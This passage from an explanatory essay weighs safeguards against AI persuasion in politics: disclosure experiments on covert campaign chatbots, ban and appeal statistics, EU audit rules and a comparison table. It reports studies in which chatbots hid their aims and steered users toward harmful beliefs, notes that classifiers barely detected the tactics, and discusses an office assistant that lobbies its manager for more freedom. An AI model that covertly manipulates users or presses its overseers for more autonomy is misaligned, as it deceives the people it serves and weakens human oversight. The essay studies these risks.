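Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect. This is close to the comparison missing from Google DeepMind's experiment, in which both versions of Gemini concealed their purpose. It suggests that much of a covert chatbot's persuasive effect depends on people not knowing its aim, but that a good deal remains when they do.

The disclosure also seems to have affected people with different views fairly evenly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that its effect depended on whether people had supported the policy beforehand, and they estimated a reduction for all 60 policies. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because their statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average. Even so, it would be hard to get similarly even results from a content filter.

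The experiment doesn't show how much support an honest campaign would lose through disclosure. The people who saw the instructions learned that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal, which is a good reason to distrust it. They rated the conversation as more manipulative, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. The library volunteers' chatbot has no such instruction to reveal, so they might lose much less support. But the researchers presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so knowing that a campaign was involved can't by itself explain the halving. A rule that required only a sponsor's name might achieve less.

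Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. In real life, many people might close the window when they read the disclosure. That would protect them from a covert advocate, but it would also keep them from hearing an honest one.

Smith and colleagues tested a more detailed warning on 488 Americans who wanted a chatbot's advice on everyday matters such as managing money. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards harmful beliefs. After its third reply, some people saw a notice that it might be manipulative and tags identifying its tactics and hidden motives. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with 15.3 for people who saw no warnings.

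Those warnings worked only because the researchers could read the chatbot's private plan for each reply. When two of them tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11). A developer that can read a business's instructions has some of the researchers' advantage, but an outside watchdog with only a transcript has almost none. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so nobody knows how much the same warnings would damage trust in honest advice.

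The EU's regulation on political advertising is a model for a better rule. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots. If the EU extended it to them, it would also need a way to check the disclosures, since a dishonest campaign can misstate its purpose.

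### Audits, published figures and appeals

Audits help outsiders check whether a company applies its other rules fairly, and appeals give people harmed by a mistake a way to correct it, though neither stops manipulation directly.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed the ban in 42,000 cases, or about 11%. In the previous six months, it reversed 1,700 out of 52,000, or about 3%. The rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of people. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists some reasons for a ban that have nothing to do with speech, such as opening an account from an unsupported country.

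Because Anthropic doesn't break these totals down by rule, they give little information about political speech, and a very poor record there could go unnoticed. Suppose 4,000 of the appeals concerned political content and Anthropic reversed half of those bans. If it also reversed 40,000 of the other 394,000, the overall figure would still be 11%.

OpenAI publishes less about bans for a general audience. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures on government data requests and child safety, but no worldwide total for bans or appeals. According to its *Transparency & content moderation* page, users can appeal by email or through OpenAI's support service, but the company says only that it "may" tell them its reasons and "may" reassess the decision.

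Users in the EU have stronger rights under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they can challenge certain decisions through an internal complaints system, and the law also provides for settling disputes out of court. OpenAI's published data break down its actions by type of violation, method of detection and kind of restriction, while Anthropic's totals have no such breakdown. OpenAI also reports that it received no formal orders from EU governments about illegal content or users' information in 2025, though this doesn't rule out informal pressure.

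Appeals can correct many mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in the law's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Those decisions included removing posts and making them less visible, so the rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's. Independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases, so the platforms decided nearly all the appeals.

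The EU will soon require outside audits of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified it as a very large search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Services of this size must assess and reduce risks to society every year, publish the results and undergo independent audits (DSA Observatory, *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*).

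Those risks include negative effects on civic discourse, and Mchangama worries that duties to address such risks are too vague. In *From First to Second Iteration*, Liberties and EPD found no substantive improvement in how the largest services handled risks to civic discourse between their first published assessments and those of November 2025, and complained that the services still mostly blamed bad actors.

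The biggest gap in these figures is refusals. If Claude declines to write a leaflet, the volunteer doesn't get a case number or a formal decision to appeal, and the refusal doesn't count as a ban. Yet the free-speech objection applies most strongly to refusals. An auditor could fill part of the gap by sampling refused requests for each side of a dispute. To check rules on conduct, the auditor could set up two harmless test networks of fake accounts, one praising data centres and one criticising them, and see which the company found first.

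### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Campaign chatbot | Fake residents | Vaccination poster | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for severe harm | Leaves it alone unless the model reaches the threshold | Misses them | Leaves it alone unless the model reaches the threshold | Google would treat it as misalignment |
| Rules on means | Allow it | Stop them | Allow it | Stop lies and concealment, but allow open lobbying |
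| Rules on conduct across accounts | Allow it | Stop them | Allow it | Miss it in one office, but might detect it across many |
| Disclosure of the AI and its sponsor | Already made, perhaps at some cost in votes | Would expose them, but they won't comply | Already made if the body signs the poster | Hardly helps, since the manager knows it is an AI |
| Audits, figures and appeals | Help it contest a mistaken ban | Show whether the company also catches the other side's fakes | Show whether the company treats both sides' frightening pictures alike | Can find the habit before release |

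The fake residents are the strongest example in favor of the safeguards. Two kinds of rule stop them, and neither requires anyone to take a position on the library or even check the residents' factual claims. The rules also allow the campaign chatbot without anyone judging its opinion, unless an opponent disputes its accuracy.

None of the safeguards in the table fully deals with an office assistant that lobbies openly and truthfully. That case needs the separate rule that a model may not press uninvited for more freedom. To enforce the rule, the developer has to recognise what the model is asking for, which is a judgement about content, and may have to check claims such as the one about 400 approved payments. But the developer doesn't have to take a side in any dispute between citizens.

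In the vaccination case, a company that restricts misleading appeals to fear as well as lies has to judge a disputed question. The same problem arises when a campaign cites a poor study. Anyone can establish that a study doesn't exist, but deciding that a real one is too weak to quote means entering a scientific argument, sometimes one that divides the parties. Choosing which outcomes count as severe harm can also require judging a disputed question. A company can stay out of these disputes by restricting only fabricated evidence, but then it has to let the vaccine's opponents use their photograph too.
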